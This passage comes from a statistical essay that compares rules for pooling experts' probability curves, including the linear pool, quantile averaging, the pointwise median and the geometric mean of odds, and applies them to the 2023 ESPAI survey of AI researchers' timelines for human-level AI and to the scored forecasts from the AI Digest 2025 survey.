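Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call this horizontal averaging and the linear pool vertical averaging. The names describe the direction of averaging on a graph with dates along the bottom and probabilities up the side.

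In the example, the three 50% dates are 5, 20 and 80 years, so the pooled 50% date is their average, 35 years. The same calculation gives 5.3 years for 10% and 116 years for 90%. All three pooled dates lie on a single exponential curve with a median of 35 years. In general, if the individual curves differ only in how far they are shifted or stretched along the time axis, their quantile average has the same shape.

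When people disagree sharply, averaging their quantiles can produce a forecast that none of them considers possible. In the earlier case, one respondent was certain that HLMI was 5 to 10 years away and the other that it was 40 to 50. Their quantile average runs from 22.5 to 30 years, a range that both had ruled out.

In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) showed mathematically that both rules give the same mean date, but that the quantile average has the lower variance. In the example, the mean is about 50 years under either rule, but the standard deviation is 83 years for the linear pool and 50 for the quantile average.

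A forecast's mean is the average of its dates Q(p) over all probabilities p from 0 to 1. Averaging over people and then over probabilities gives the same number as averaging in the other order, so quantile averaging and the linear pool have the same mean. The variance is the average squared date minus the square of the mean. Quantile averaging averages people's dates at each probability before squaring, while the linear pool averages their squared dates. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the quantile average can't have a larger variance than the linear pool. The variances are equal only if everyone has the same curve.

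In the example, the two rules give the same mean but medians that differ by a factor of two. The difference matters because ESPAI's readers quote medians. Also, anyone who thinks there is some chance that HLMI will never arrive has no finite mean date.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, describes the rule in terms of densities, or how steeply each curve rises. At any given probability, the steepness of the quantile average is the harmonic mean of the individual steepnesses, which stays close to the smallest of them. At their own medians, the three respondents' curves rise by 6.9, 1.7 and 0.4 percentage points a year. The ordinary average of these is 3.0, but the harmonic mean is 1.0. The slowest forecast therefore has most of the influence. Doubling all of the 80-year respondent's dates moves the pooled median from 35 to 62 years, while halving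 the 5-year respondent's dates moves it by less than a year.

### What one answer of "never" does to an average date

If a respondent answers "never" to the 90% question, her 90% date is infinite, and so is the average of everyone's 90% dates. The average date is also infinite at every other probability her curve never reaches. Suppose one of the 1,714 HLMI respondents thought there was a 5% chance that HLMI would ever arrive, and everyone else was sure that it would. The quantile average could never rise above 5%, whereas the linear pool would level off at 99.94%.

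Replacing "never" with a large number only hides the problem. Half of the 2023 respondents stated dates directly, so an analyst can average their raw answers at each probability without fitting any curves. The averages in Adamczewski's tables are 41 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 1,310 years for 50% and about 457,000 years for 90%. The median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years.

The figure for 90% depends almost entirely on the 100,000,000 years that the analysts substituted for "never". If they had substituted a billion years, it would be about ten times as large, but the published curves would be the same. The figure for 50% is too small to include even one "never". About 857 people answered, so a single reply of a million years would account for most of it.

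Adamczewski concludes that quantile averaging would put any probability of HLMI "essentially infinitely many years away". He also considers the geometric mean of the years, which is the n-th root of the product of n answers. In the example, this gives a median of 20 years, since 5 × 20 × 80 = 20³. But a single infinite answer still makes the result infinite, and an answer of zero years makes it zero.

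Taylor and Meng propose a compromise that averages the curves along a slanted line, between the horizontal and the vertical. The combined curve has the same mean as under both rules and a lower variance than the linear pool. The method also works when an individual curve has a flat stretch, where ordinary quantile averaging has no unique date to use. But analysts have to choose the angle, ideally from a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and no such record exists for HLMI.

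### Taking the middle respondent at each date

The pointwise median replaces the average with the middle value:

F(t) = median of F₁(t), F₂(t), …, Fₙ(t)

The three exponential curves in the example never cross, so the 20-year respondent is in the middle at every date and the pooled curve is hers. It reaches 10% after 3.0 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 66. The curve would stay the same if the other two made their forecasts far more extreme, even if the 80-year respondent switched to "never". In a large survey, the pooled date can't become "never" at any probability until about half the respondents give that answer.

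The drawback of this robustness is that the rule ignores how far away the other forecasts are. The pooled mean is 29 years, compared with 50 for the linear pool and the quantile average. Someone who cares about the small chance of a very early arrival may not want a rule that discards the 5-year respondent's forecast because two others disagree with her.

Unlike averaging, taking the median gives the same curve whether it is applied to the probabilities at each date or to the dates at each probability. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had not found a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora and colleagues, 2013) had shown that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions, and Taylor and Meng later extended the result to medians taken along slanted lines.

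The proof is short for an odd number of respondents with continuous, strictly increasing curves. Let there be 2m + 1 respondents, and let p be the median of their probabilities at a date t.

- At least m + 1 people have Fᵢ(t) ≥ p. Their curves have already reached p by date t, so each of them has Qᵢ(p) ≤ t.
- At least m + 1 people have Fᵢ(t) ≤ p. Their curves reach p at date t or later, so each of them has Qᵢ(p) ≥ t.

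The median of the dates Qᵢ(p) is the (m + 1)-th smallest. It is therefore no later than t and no earlier than t, so it equals t.

With an even number of people, the usual median is the average of the two middle values, and averaging two probabilities can give a different curve from averaging two dates. This applies to the 2023 HLMI and FAOL samples, which have 1,714 and 774 people, but in samples of that size the two middle values are usually so close that the difference is negligible.

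The middle respondent doesn't have to be the same person at every date. Here are three imaginary respondents whose curves do cross, with their dates in years from the survey:

| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Respondent B | 2 | 25 | 150 |
| Respondent C | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Pointwise median | 5 (A's date) | 25 (B's date) | 60 (C's date) |

None of the three forecasters holds the forecast in the last row. A thinks HLMI is 90% likely within 30 years, B thinks there is a substantial chance that it will take more than a century, and C thinks it is unlikely in the next ten years. Adamczewski describes his own median curve with the words "the median expert thinks", but warns that this is a simplification because no expert directly answered questions about the years in his summary. The crossing curves are another reason for caution, since there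 may be no expert whose forecast matches the median curve.

### Averaging the odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 75% is 3:1. The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds and takes the n-th root:

O(t) = [O₁(t) · O₂(t) · … · Oₙ(t)]^(1/n), where Oᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(t) / (1 − Fᵢ(t))

The pooled probability is then O(t) / (1 + O(t)). Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result.

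At 20 years, the 5-year respondent's odds are 15:1, the 20-year respondent's are 1:1, and the 80-year respondent's are about 0.19:1 (1:5.3). The product of these odds is 2.84 and its cube root is 1.42, which corresponds to 59%. The linear pool gives 53%. The odds rule gives a higher figure because 15:1 is further from even odds, in ratio terms, than 1:5.3.

The gap between the rules widens over time. After 44 years the odds rule reaches 90%, although the 20-year respondent is only at 78% and the 80-year respondent at 32%. By then the 5-year respondent's odds are 445:1, and they roughly double every five years. Her growing certainty hardly affects the linear pool after the first few decades, because moving from 99% to 99.9% adds almost nothing to an average of probabilities.

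A very low probability pulls the geometric mean of odds down much more than it pulls down the ordinary average. In Adamczewski's example, one forecast stays at 10% while the other drops from 1% to 0.1%. The ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. He finds this sensitivity attractive in theory, provided that people mean their extreme forecasts literally.

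The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the same pair of 1% and 10% to argue for the ordinary average. In its example, two experts give these figures to a reader who knows nothing about the subject or which expert to trust. If the reader thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability of the event is the average of their figures, 5.5%. This is again the mixture reading of the linear pool. The odds rule needs a different justification, for example that an expert who gives 1% has found strong evidence that the other lacks.

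When analysts pool odds, the probability of arrival during a given period also depends on whether they subtract two points on the pooled curve or pool the respondents' odds for that period directly. In the three-person example, the pooled curve gives 33% for arrival within ten years and 59% within twenty, so subtracting gives 26% for the second decade. Pooling the respondents' odds of arrival during the second decade gives 15%.

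### Why 0% and 100% break the rule

One answer of 0% makes the product of the odds zero, so the pooled probability is 0% whatever the other answers are. One answer of 100% makes the product infinite, so the pooled probability is 100%. If both occur at the same date, the product is zero times infinity, which is undefined.

ESPAI has many such answers. In the fixed-years framing, at least 15% of the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 0% chance within ten years. When Adamczewski combined the HLMI and FAOL answers, about a quarter of the individual curves reached 100%, after rounding, by 2103. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, an online discussion of Adamczewski's results, Grilo (2025) thinks these people are overconfident. But some of that certainty comes from the fitted curves, because the survey had no question about 2103.

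Software can store a probability as small as 10⁻¹⁸, but it rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. Adamczewski notes that very high probabilities therefore become certainties while equally extreme low ones don't become zero, which adds a bias toward early forecasts. More careful programming could fix the rounding, but not the answers of 0% and 100% that respondents entered.

### Extremizing

Some forecasters then push the pooled probability away from 50%, which they call extremizing. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* argues for this. A common method is to replace the pooled odds O(t) with O(t)^a, where a is greater than 1.

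One argument for extremizing is that people have different evidence. Suppose two people begin at even odds, and each then sees an independent piece of evidence that raises their odds to 7:3, or 70%. Someone who had seen both pieces would have odds of 49:9, or 84%. Averaging the two people's odds gives only 7:3, and squaring that average gives 49:9. If both people had seen the same piece of evidence, 70% would be right and extremizing would make the forecast worse.

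Squaring the pooled odds (a = 2) raises the pooled probability at 20 years in the three-person example from 59% to 67%. The pooled median stays at 16.3 years, because odds of 1 are still 1 when squared. But the curve becomes much steeper, reaching 10% at 7.5 years instead of 2.9 and 90% at 29 years instead of 44.

Choosing *a* for a survey like ESPAI would be largely guesswork. Forecasters can estimate it from many past questions with known outcomes, but no such set exists for HLMI. AI researchers also read much of the same literature, so their evidence overlaps by an unknown amount. The method also treats 50% as the natural starting point at every date. This makes little sense for a CDF, because the probability of HLMI within one year must be lower than the probability within a hundred years unless there is no chance of it arriving in between.

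### What happens when analysts cap the odds

Adamczewski was able to apply the geometric mean of odds to ESPAI by first winsorizing the probabilities, which means raising any below a chosen floor to that floor and lowering any above a matching ceiling to that ceiling. He then varied these limits and compared the resulting curves with the one produced by the published kind of average.

By his own "very informal" comparison, the ordinary average of probabilities looks roughly like a geometric mean of odds with limits of 10% and 90%, for both HLMI and FAOL. The three-person example behaves in much the same way:

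| Pooling rule | Probability at 20 years | Probability at 44 years |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, no limits | 59% | 90% |
| Limits of 1% and 99% | 59% | 85% |
| Limits of 10% and 90% | 54% | 71% |
| Linear pool | 53% | 70% |

On this comparison, the published curves treat a respondent who says 99.9% much like one who says 90%. Adamczewski considers such limits on probabilities extreme. Half of the respondents had to give dates for exactly 10% and 90%, and it would be odd to ask for those probabilities and then distrust anything more extreme.

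He doesn't recommend capped odds for a headline result, because the limits are subjective and have a very large effect. The limits also distort both ends of the curve. With limits of 10% and 90%, the pooled curve starts at 10% on the day of the survey and never rises above 90%.

### The median and the average on the 2023 answers

That left Adamczewski with two rules he considered usable, the linear pool and the pointwise median. He compared them for HLMI, FAOL and four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. He applied both rules to the same gamma curves, so any difference came from the choice of rule.

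In all six cases, the median curve starts below the average curve, later overtakes it, and has its probability in a narrower range of dates. The three-person example shows the same crossing, after about 25 years.

For example, in the FAOL answers for 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the individual curves show very low probabilities, but a minority with high ones raises the average far above the median. By 2200 the median has overtaken the average. By 2500 most of the curves are close to certainty, but a minority with lower probabilities still keeps the average well below them. The HLMI answers show the same pattern with less skew.

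In his own summary of the survey, Adamczewski used the median and his flexible curves, and merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into one sample with equal weight on each question. His comparison table therefore combines the effects of several changes. The merging has a large effect and the flexible curves a small one.

Under the linear pool, the merged curve is the average of the HLMI and FAOL curves, so the effect of merging alone can be estimated. In 2051 the FAOL curve is at 20% and the HLMI curve at about 52%, so the merged curve would be at about 36%. In 2110 they are at 50% and 80%, so it would be at 65%. A straight line between these two points crosses 50% around 2080, but the merged curve probably crosses it a few years earlier because both curves flatten as they rise. The third row of the table gives estimates made this way, and the other rows are Adamczewski's.

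| Answers and pooling rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Merged, linear pool (estimate) | about 2037 | 2070s | after 2140 |
| Merged, pointwise median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Merging HLMI and FAOL accounts for nearly all of the shift in the median year from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski also plotted the two separately, using the median rule and flexible curves, and notes that the resulting median years are very similar to those in the original paper.

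The raw HLMI answers allow a rough check of the 2047 date. Among respondents who stated dates, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. Among those who stated probabilities, the median answer reached 50% at the 40-year horizon. The pointwise median of the whole sample must lie between the medians of its two halves, so its 50% date is between 2043 and 2063, a range that includes 2047.

The pooling rule has much more effect on the other two dates. At 20%, the date moves from 2031 to 2048, and merging explains about 6 of those 17 years and the median rule about 11. At 80%, merging would delay the date by at least thirty years, but the median rule more than reverses that, so the final date is 2103, seven years earlier than for HLMI alone. Grilo's title asks whether experts' timelines are longer than people have heard. On these figures, they are longer at 20%, mostly because of the median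 rule, and at 50%, mostly because the FAOL answers now count, but slightly shorter at 80%.

The FAOL median of 2110 in the table is six years earlier than the published 2116, which Adamczewski quotes in his text. His HLMI median matches the paper exactly. He doesn't explain the FAOL discrepancy, but the curve is so flat that six years amounts to only about three percentage points. Slightly different fits for the people who answered 0% at every horizon could produce that gap.

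Portfolio gives separate median years for HLMI and FAOL, so these figures do not come from a merged sample. Going by the 2023 comparison, if AI Impacts did switch to the pointwise median for the fourth round, the switch probably moved the 2042 figure only slightly, but it would have moved the dates for 10% and 90% much more.

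## What makes one pooling rule better than another

Adamczewski used the pointwise median in his summary of the 2023 survey, but he has "very low" confidence that it improves on the linear pool. He chose it because it gives the same curve whether you take the median of the dates or of the probabilities. This is convenient, but it doesn't make the curve a more accurate forecast or a fairer account of what researchers think.

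### Describing a group and forecasting an event

People pool opinions to learn what a group believes or to get the best forecast they can from the group's answers. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish procedural from epistemic grounds for choosing a rule. The procedural grounds concern whether the pool represents the individual opinions fairly, and the epistemic grounds concern whether it reflects the evidence or tracks the truth.

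Suppose three researchers each give a milestone a 90% chance of arriving by 2040. The group's belief is 90%, but the best forecast depends on whether they share their evidence, as in the argument for extremizing. If they do, the best forecast is also 90%. If each started at even odds and saw independent evidence favoring arrival by 9:1, the odds multiply to 729:1, or 99.9%. Dietrich and List recommend a rule of this kind, multiplicative pooling, when people's evidence doesn't overlap. In that case the plain average would be a poor forecast, but 99.9% would be a poor description of the group, since none of the researchers gave that probability.

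The same conflict arises when choosing weights. A curve meant to describe what AI researchers believe should weight them all equally, but a forecaster would want to give more weight to the researchers with better judgment.

ESPAI weights all respondents equally, which suits a curve meant to describe what they believe. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and treat the predictions as only part of the evidence. But anyone who plans around the curve's 2047 date is using it as a forecast, and equal weights may suit that purpose less well.

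### Three formal criteria

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the theory of pooling and classifies the proposed solutions. Early theorists often started from a property that a good rule should have and worked out which rules have it. Three of these properties matter most for a curve of arrival dates.

**Unanimity.** If everyone has the same forecast, the pool should equal that forecast. All four rules in the previous section meet this criterion. Extremizing doesn't, because it pushes a unanimous forecast away from 50%. This can be reasonable when people have separate evidence, so even this criterion is more compelling when the pool is meant to describe the group's views than when it is meant to predict the milestone.

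**Consistency when events are merged.** Dividing a period into parts before pooling should not change its total probability, and under the linear pool it doesn't. Statisticians call this the marginalization property. The logarithmic pool lacks it. This rule takes the geometric mean of people's probabilities for each possible outcome and rescales the results to sum to 100%. Here are two respondents who agree about 2060 but not about 2040:

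| | Before 2040 | 2040 to 2060 | After 2060 or never | Total by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Respondent B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Linear pool | 45% | 45% | 10% | 90% |
| Logarithmic pool | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% | 85% |

Both respondents give a 90% probability of arrival by 2060, but the logarithmic pool gives 85%. The pool would have given 90% if the analysts had merged the first two periods before pooling.

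McConway proved in 1981 that a rule with this property must be a linear pool, provided there are at least three possible outcomes. The core of the argument is short if the same formula h turns people's probabilities into the pooled probability for every event. For two events that can't both happen, such as arrival in the 2030s and arrival in the 2040s, consistency requires

h(a₁ + b₁, …, aₙ + bₙ) = h(a₁, …, aₙ) + h(b₁, …, bₙ)

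where aᵢ and bᵢ are respondent i's probabilities for the two decades. The only formulas that satisfy this and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums, w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ. The weights must sum to 1, because the pool has to give 100% to anything that everyone considers certain. With only two outcomes, arrival by 2050 or not, the pooled probabilities just have to sum to 1, and the geometric mean of odds also manages that. It fails once the dates are divided more finely, as do quantile averaging and the pointwise median.

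Some statisticians and philosophers don't regard this consistency as a virtue. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. The professors also give their probabilities that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one of them takes that possibility seriously, the man should ignore that professor's view on the residence too. A linear pool with fixed weights can't do this, because its answer about the residence depends only on the professors' answers about it.

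ESPAI also contains some evidence of how well informed its respondents are. Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 survey in the later rounds, including any they thought AI could already do. A respondent who expects AI to need decades for a task it can already do may be badly informed about HLMI too, but the pool gives that person's HLMI curve the usual weight.

Dietrich and List add that the criterion is implausible for artificial combinations such as "snow or wind". This objection is weaker for dates, since "by 2060" is a natural event to ask about.

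Suppose everyone learns the same new fact. A pooling rule is **externally Bayesian** if it gives the same result whether they update their individual forecasts before pooling or pool first and update the result. The linear pool doesn't have this property. In the three-person example, after twenty years without HLMI, updating the pooled forecast gave a further wait of 42 years, while updating the individual forecasts and pooling them again gave 17.

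*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) showed that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only rule that passes this test. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) then described all the rules that pass. The logarithmic pool passes because evidence multiplies each person's probability for date t by the same number, L(t). This multiplies the geometric mean of those probabilities by L(t), just as updating the pool directly would.

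For the three respondents with medians of 5, 20 and 80 years, the logarithmic pool over all possible dates is another exponential curve, with a median of 11.4 years. After any wait without HLMI, the median is still 11.4 further years, whether analysts update the pooled curve or update each respondent's curve and then pool. A different rule, taking the geometric mean of odds separately at each date, gave a median of 16.3 years. After twenty years without HLMI, that rule gives a median of 12 further years if analysts update the pooled curve, and 16 if they update each respondent's curve and pool again.

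The pointwise median and quantile averaging pass in this example only because exponential forecasts look the same after any wait. Suppose one respondent spreads her forecast evenly over years 0 to 20 and another over years 30 to 50. Their quantile average runs from year 15 to year 35, with a median of 25. After ten years without arrival, updating this pooled forecast changes nothing, because it starts at year 15. But updating the individual forecasts narrows the first respondent's to years 10 to 20, and the quantile average of the updated forecasts has a median of 27.5.

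A similar failure occurs for the pointwise median when curves cross. Suppose three people give 40%, 30% and 10% for arrival by 2040, and 90%, 50% and 55% for arrival by 2060. The pooled curve is then 30% by 2040 and 55% by 2060. If 2040 passes without arrival, updating the pooled curve gives a 36% chance by 2060, while the median of the three updated forecasts is 50%.

This criterion matters for a published survey because readers have to allow for news that the respondents hadn't seen. Under an externally Bayesian rule, a reader who correctly updates the published curve gets the same curve as if the respondents had made that update before their forecasts were combined. Dietrich and List point out that under other rules, someone can influence the result by choosing when to disclose information.

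### Why no rule meets all three

| Pooling rule | Unanimity | Merged events | Evidence before or after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logarithmic pool over all dates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds at each date | Yes | No | No |
| Quantile averaging | Yes | No | No |
| Pointwise median | Yes | No | No |
| One respondent's forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the rule in the last row, which theorists call a dictatorship, the analyst picks one respondent in advance and ignores the rest. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) prove in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that no other rule satisfies the last two criteria together. As shown above, consistency under merging and unanimity leave only linear pools. Updating a linear pool on new evidence changes its weights, whereas pooling the respondents' updated forecasts uses the original weights.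 The two procedures give the same result in every case only if one respondent has all the weight from the start.

Koliander and colleagues list twelve criteria, and dictatorship satisfies ten of them. They take this as a warning that a rule can meet many criteria without being useful.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports a more basic objection from the statistician Dennis Lindley and from Genest and Zidek. A pooled distribution isn't any single person's belief, so it need not behave the way one person's beliefs should. That seems right when the pool only describes a set of forecasts. But a reader who adopts it as a personal forecast makes it one person's beliefs, and can hardly avoid caring whether they stay coherent as new information arrives.

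### The best rule depends on the score

Forecasters usually judge a probability p with a scoring rule. The Brier score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. For one event, the average score of n respondents and the score of the linear pool p̄ have a simple relationship:

average of (pᵢ − y)² − (p̄ − y)² = variance of the pᵢ

The right-hand side doesn't contain y, so the linear pool beats a randomly chosen respondent, on average, by the variance of the answers, whether or not the milestone arrives. In the three-person example, the probabilities of arrival within 20 years are 94%, 50% and 16%, and their variance is 0.10. If HLMI arrives by then, the pool scores 0.22 and the respondents average 0.32. If it doesn't, the pool scores 0.28 and they average 0.38.

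This gives the linear pool some epistemic support, although Dietrich and List think it has only procedural grounds. The geometric mean of odds also has this kind of guarantee, under log loss. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a general result by Neyman and Roughgarden that every proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards people for stating their real probabilities, has its own matching pool. That pool guarantees the largest possible improvement over trusting an expert chosen at random. Analysts therefore can't call a pooling rule the most accurate without first choosing a scoring rule.

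### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them underconfident

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated unless the forecasts are identical or one of them has all the weight.

Suppose two people forecast 1,000 yes-or-no questions, half of which turn out yes. Each sees a separate clue that points the right way 70% of the time, so each says 70% or 30%, and each is calibrated. Their average does the following:

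| Average forecast | Number of questions | Number that turn out yes | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 290 | 245 | 84% |
| 50% | 420 | 210 | 50% |
| 30% | 290 | 45 | 16% |

When both clues point the same way, the average is too close to 50% because it treats two pieces of evidence as one.

The general proof for two people takes a few lines. Let p and q be their forecasts, m = (p + q)/2 the average, and E[ ] the long-run mean over many questions. If p is calibrated, E[yp] = E[p²], and likewise for q. If m were calibrated too, E[ym] would have to equal E[m²]. But

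E[ym] − E[m²] = (E[p²] + E[q²])/2 − E[(p + q)²]/4 = E[(p − q)²]/4

This gap is positive if the two people ever disagree. A positive gap means the average forecast is underconfident, because outcomes vary more strongly with it than they should. The gap grows with disagreement, and *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) makes the same point about crowds with more diverse forecasts.

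The usual reply is that real people aren't calibrated. If the two forecasters in the example exaggerate, and say 84% or 16% when each one's clue alone justifies only 70% or 30%, their average is calibrated. The average is 84% when both clues point to yes, and 84% of those events happen. Their exaggeration exactly cancels the underconfidence that averaging introduces. If they exaggerate further and say 95%, the average is overconfident.

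For full curves, *Combining Predictive Distributions* suggests that the linear pool has worked so well on overly narrow forecasts partly because it produces a wider curve. Whether the ESPAI curve is too wide therefore depends on whether AI researchers are overconfident about HLMI. The many answers of 0% and 100% suggest that some are, but nobody can measure by how much.

Several methods correct the pool's width. Exterior trimming drops the lowest and highest forecasts before averaging, and trimming as much as possible leaves the pointwise median. The beta-transformed linear pool averages the probabilities and then passes the result through another curve with two adjustable parameters, α and β. It is the same as the ordinary linear pool when both are 1. Setting both to 3 turns 70% into 84% and leaves 50% unchanged, which almost exactly corrects the pooled probability in the example with the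 two calibrated forecasters. According to *Forecast combinations*, a Bayesian version substantially outperformed the linear pool in simulations and empirical examples.

*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the beta transform to forecasts of when something will happen, as in ESPAI, and notes that analysts must estimate the parameters from training data. Weather services have such data, but nobody has it for HLMI, and the results depend heavily on the parameters. Setting both to 3 would leave the 2023 median at 2047 but cut the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 to 0.9% and raise the 80% chance by 2110 to 94%.

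### What past records show about pooling

The evidence that combining forecasts helps is much stronger than the evidence for any particular way of combining them. *Combining forecasts* (1989), a literature review, concluded that combining can substantially improve accuracy and that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complicated ones. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes a similar finding from Winkler and Poses (1993), that simple averages seemed to do at least as well as more complex methods. This favours the linear pool as a default, although theoretical results show that it can be badly calibrated.

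However, AI timelines lack the long series of outcomes available in most fields that can compare pooling rules. *Combining Predictive Distributions* tests its methods on daily maximum temperatures at Seattle-Tacoma Airport and on S&P 500 returns. With data like these, analysts can estimate a correction on past outcomes and check it on later ones. HLMI will arrive at most once, perhaps decades from now.

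Shared evidence is another difference. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* builds the dependence between experts into the pooled forecast. The effect of such dependence is easiest to see in a simple average. If n people make errors with standard deviation σ, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has standard deviation

σ · √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

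Suppose each of the 1,714 HLMI respondents is typically off by 20 years. If their errors were independent, the average would typically be off by about half a year. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would typically be off by 14 years, compared with 15 years for an average of only ten people. AI researchers draw on overlapping evidence, so a large sample does little to protect against a mistake that most of them share.

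Performance weighting is meant to improve the pool by giving more weight to experts who forecast well. In Cooke's method, the best-known version, experts also answer questions from their own field whose answers the analysts know or will soon know. Experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow get more weight, and those who do badly may get none.

ESPAI's four narrow tasks per person are too few to distinguish calibrated respondents from overconfident ones. A calibrated respondent's range from the 10% date to the 90% date contains the true date 80% of the time, while an overconfident respondent's range might contain it half the time. If analysts trust anyone whose range contains the true date for at least three of the four tasks, they reject the calibrated respondent 18% of the time and accept the overconfident one 31% of the time. These figures assume that the four outcomes are independent.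 A surprisingly fast year for AI would make many tasks arrive early together, so the four outcomes would provide even less information.

### Forecasts about AI that can already be scored

AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The table gives the seven questions with numerical answers. The first five concern benchmarks in machine-learning research, software engineering, cybersecurity, computer use and mathematics.

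| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench score | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median was close on two benchmarks and within about 13 points on two others, but it missed Cybench by 20 points and revenue by almost half. So median forecasts about AI can be accurate a year ahead, at least on benchmarks. The comparison covers only the median, so we can't tell from it whether an average would have been better.

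Three further questions, about whether OpenAI would raise its models' official risk level in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy, allow a rough test of extremizing. The median probabilities were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three levels rose. The medians' average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Extremizing by squaring the odds would have worsened it to 0.286. But if the weapons level had stayed the same, the medians would have scored 0.124 and the squared odds 0.056. Changing one outcome reverses the result, so three questions are far too few to choose a rule.

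The survey also bears on performance weighting. Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than in ESPAI. Epoch AI found that this half did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected HLMI later, with no statistically significant difference. Weighting people by their accuracy over one year would therefore have done little to settle their disagreement about HLMI. Epoch AI's plausible explanation is that some people expect HLMI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, not because they expect slow benchmark progress.

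ESPAI's own tasks would be a better test of its curves, since the respondents and the method are the same as for HLMI. In the 2023 round, the aggregate curve gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Analysts could establish when each task became feasible, then compare how much probability the linear pool, the pointwise median and other rules had given to that date. Adamczewski's comparison of the rules shows how far their curves differ but doesn't test their accuracy.

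Scoring the tasks would be difficult. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a task without one may also be feasible if no laboratory has tried it. The tasks with clear answers would therefore be mostly those that arrived early, which favours rules that give early dates. Gamma curves also start at the survey date, so every pool of them puts its median too late for a task that was already feasible by then.

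Even the arrival of HLMI would say little about which rule is best. In the three-person example, each rule gives the following probability to the year in which it arrives:

| Pooling rule | Arrival after 20 years | Arrival after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.1% | 0.16% |
| Quantile averaging | 1.3% | 0.27% |
| Pointwise median | 1.7% | 0.11% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.2% | 0.02% |

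The geometric mean of odds does best if HLMI takes 20 years to arrive, and worst if it takes 100. At 20 years, it beats the linear pool by only a factor of two, and a difference that small from a single event is weak evidence for a general rule.

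## How the average hides disagreement

A pooled 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 could mean that every respondent answered 50%, or that half answered 0% and the other half 100%.

Whole curves have the same problem. If a thousand people all held the forecast in the 2023 average curve for HLMI, their average would be that curve. It would also be that curve if each person were certain of a single year, with 100 naming a year up to 2027, 100 a year from 2028 to 2031, 300 a year from 2032 to 2047, 300 a year from 2048 to 2110, and 200 a later year or never. People in the first group share the same uncertainty about when HLMI will arrive, whereas those in the second are each certain but disagree, so most of them must be wrong.

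### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

A pooled forecast is spread out partly because each person is unsure (uncertainty within respondents) and partly because people's forecasts differ (disagreement between respondents). At any single date, an exact formula separates the two. If pᵢ is respondent i's probability of arrival by that date and p is the average, then

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

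The left side is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p. It is zero when p is 0% or 100%, and largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. The first term on the right is the average of this quantity across the respondents' own forecasts. The second term measures how far apart their forecasts are.

The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is p minus the average of pᵢ², and the variance of the pᵢ is the average of pᵢ² minus p². When we add the two, the average of pᵢ² cancels, which leaves p − p², or p(1 − p). This result is a special case of the law of total variance.

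The table applies the formula to the three respondents with medians of 5, 20 and 80 years.

| Years from survey | Pooled probability | Total p(1 − p) | Uncertainty within | Disagreement between | Share from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
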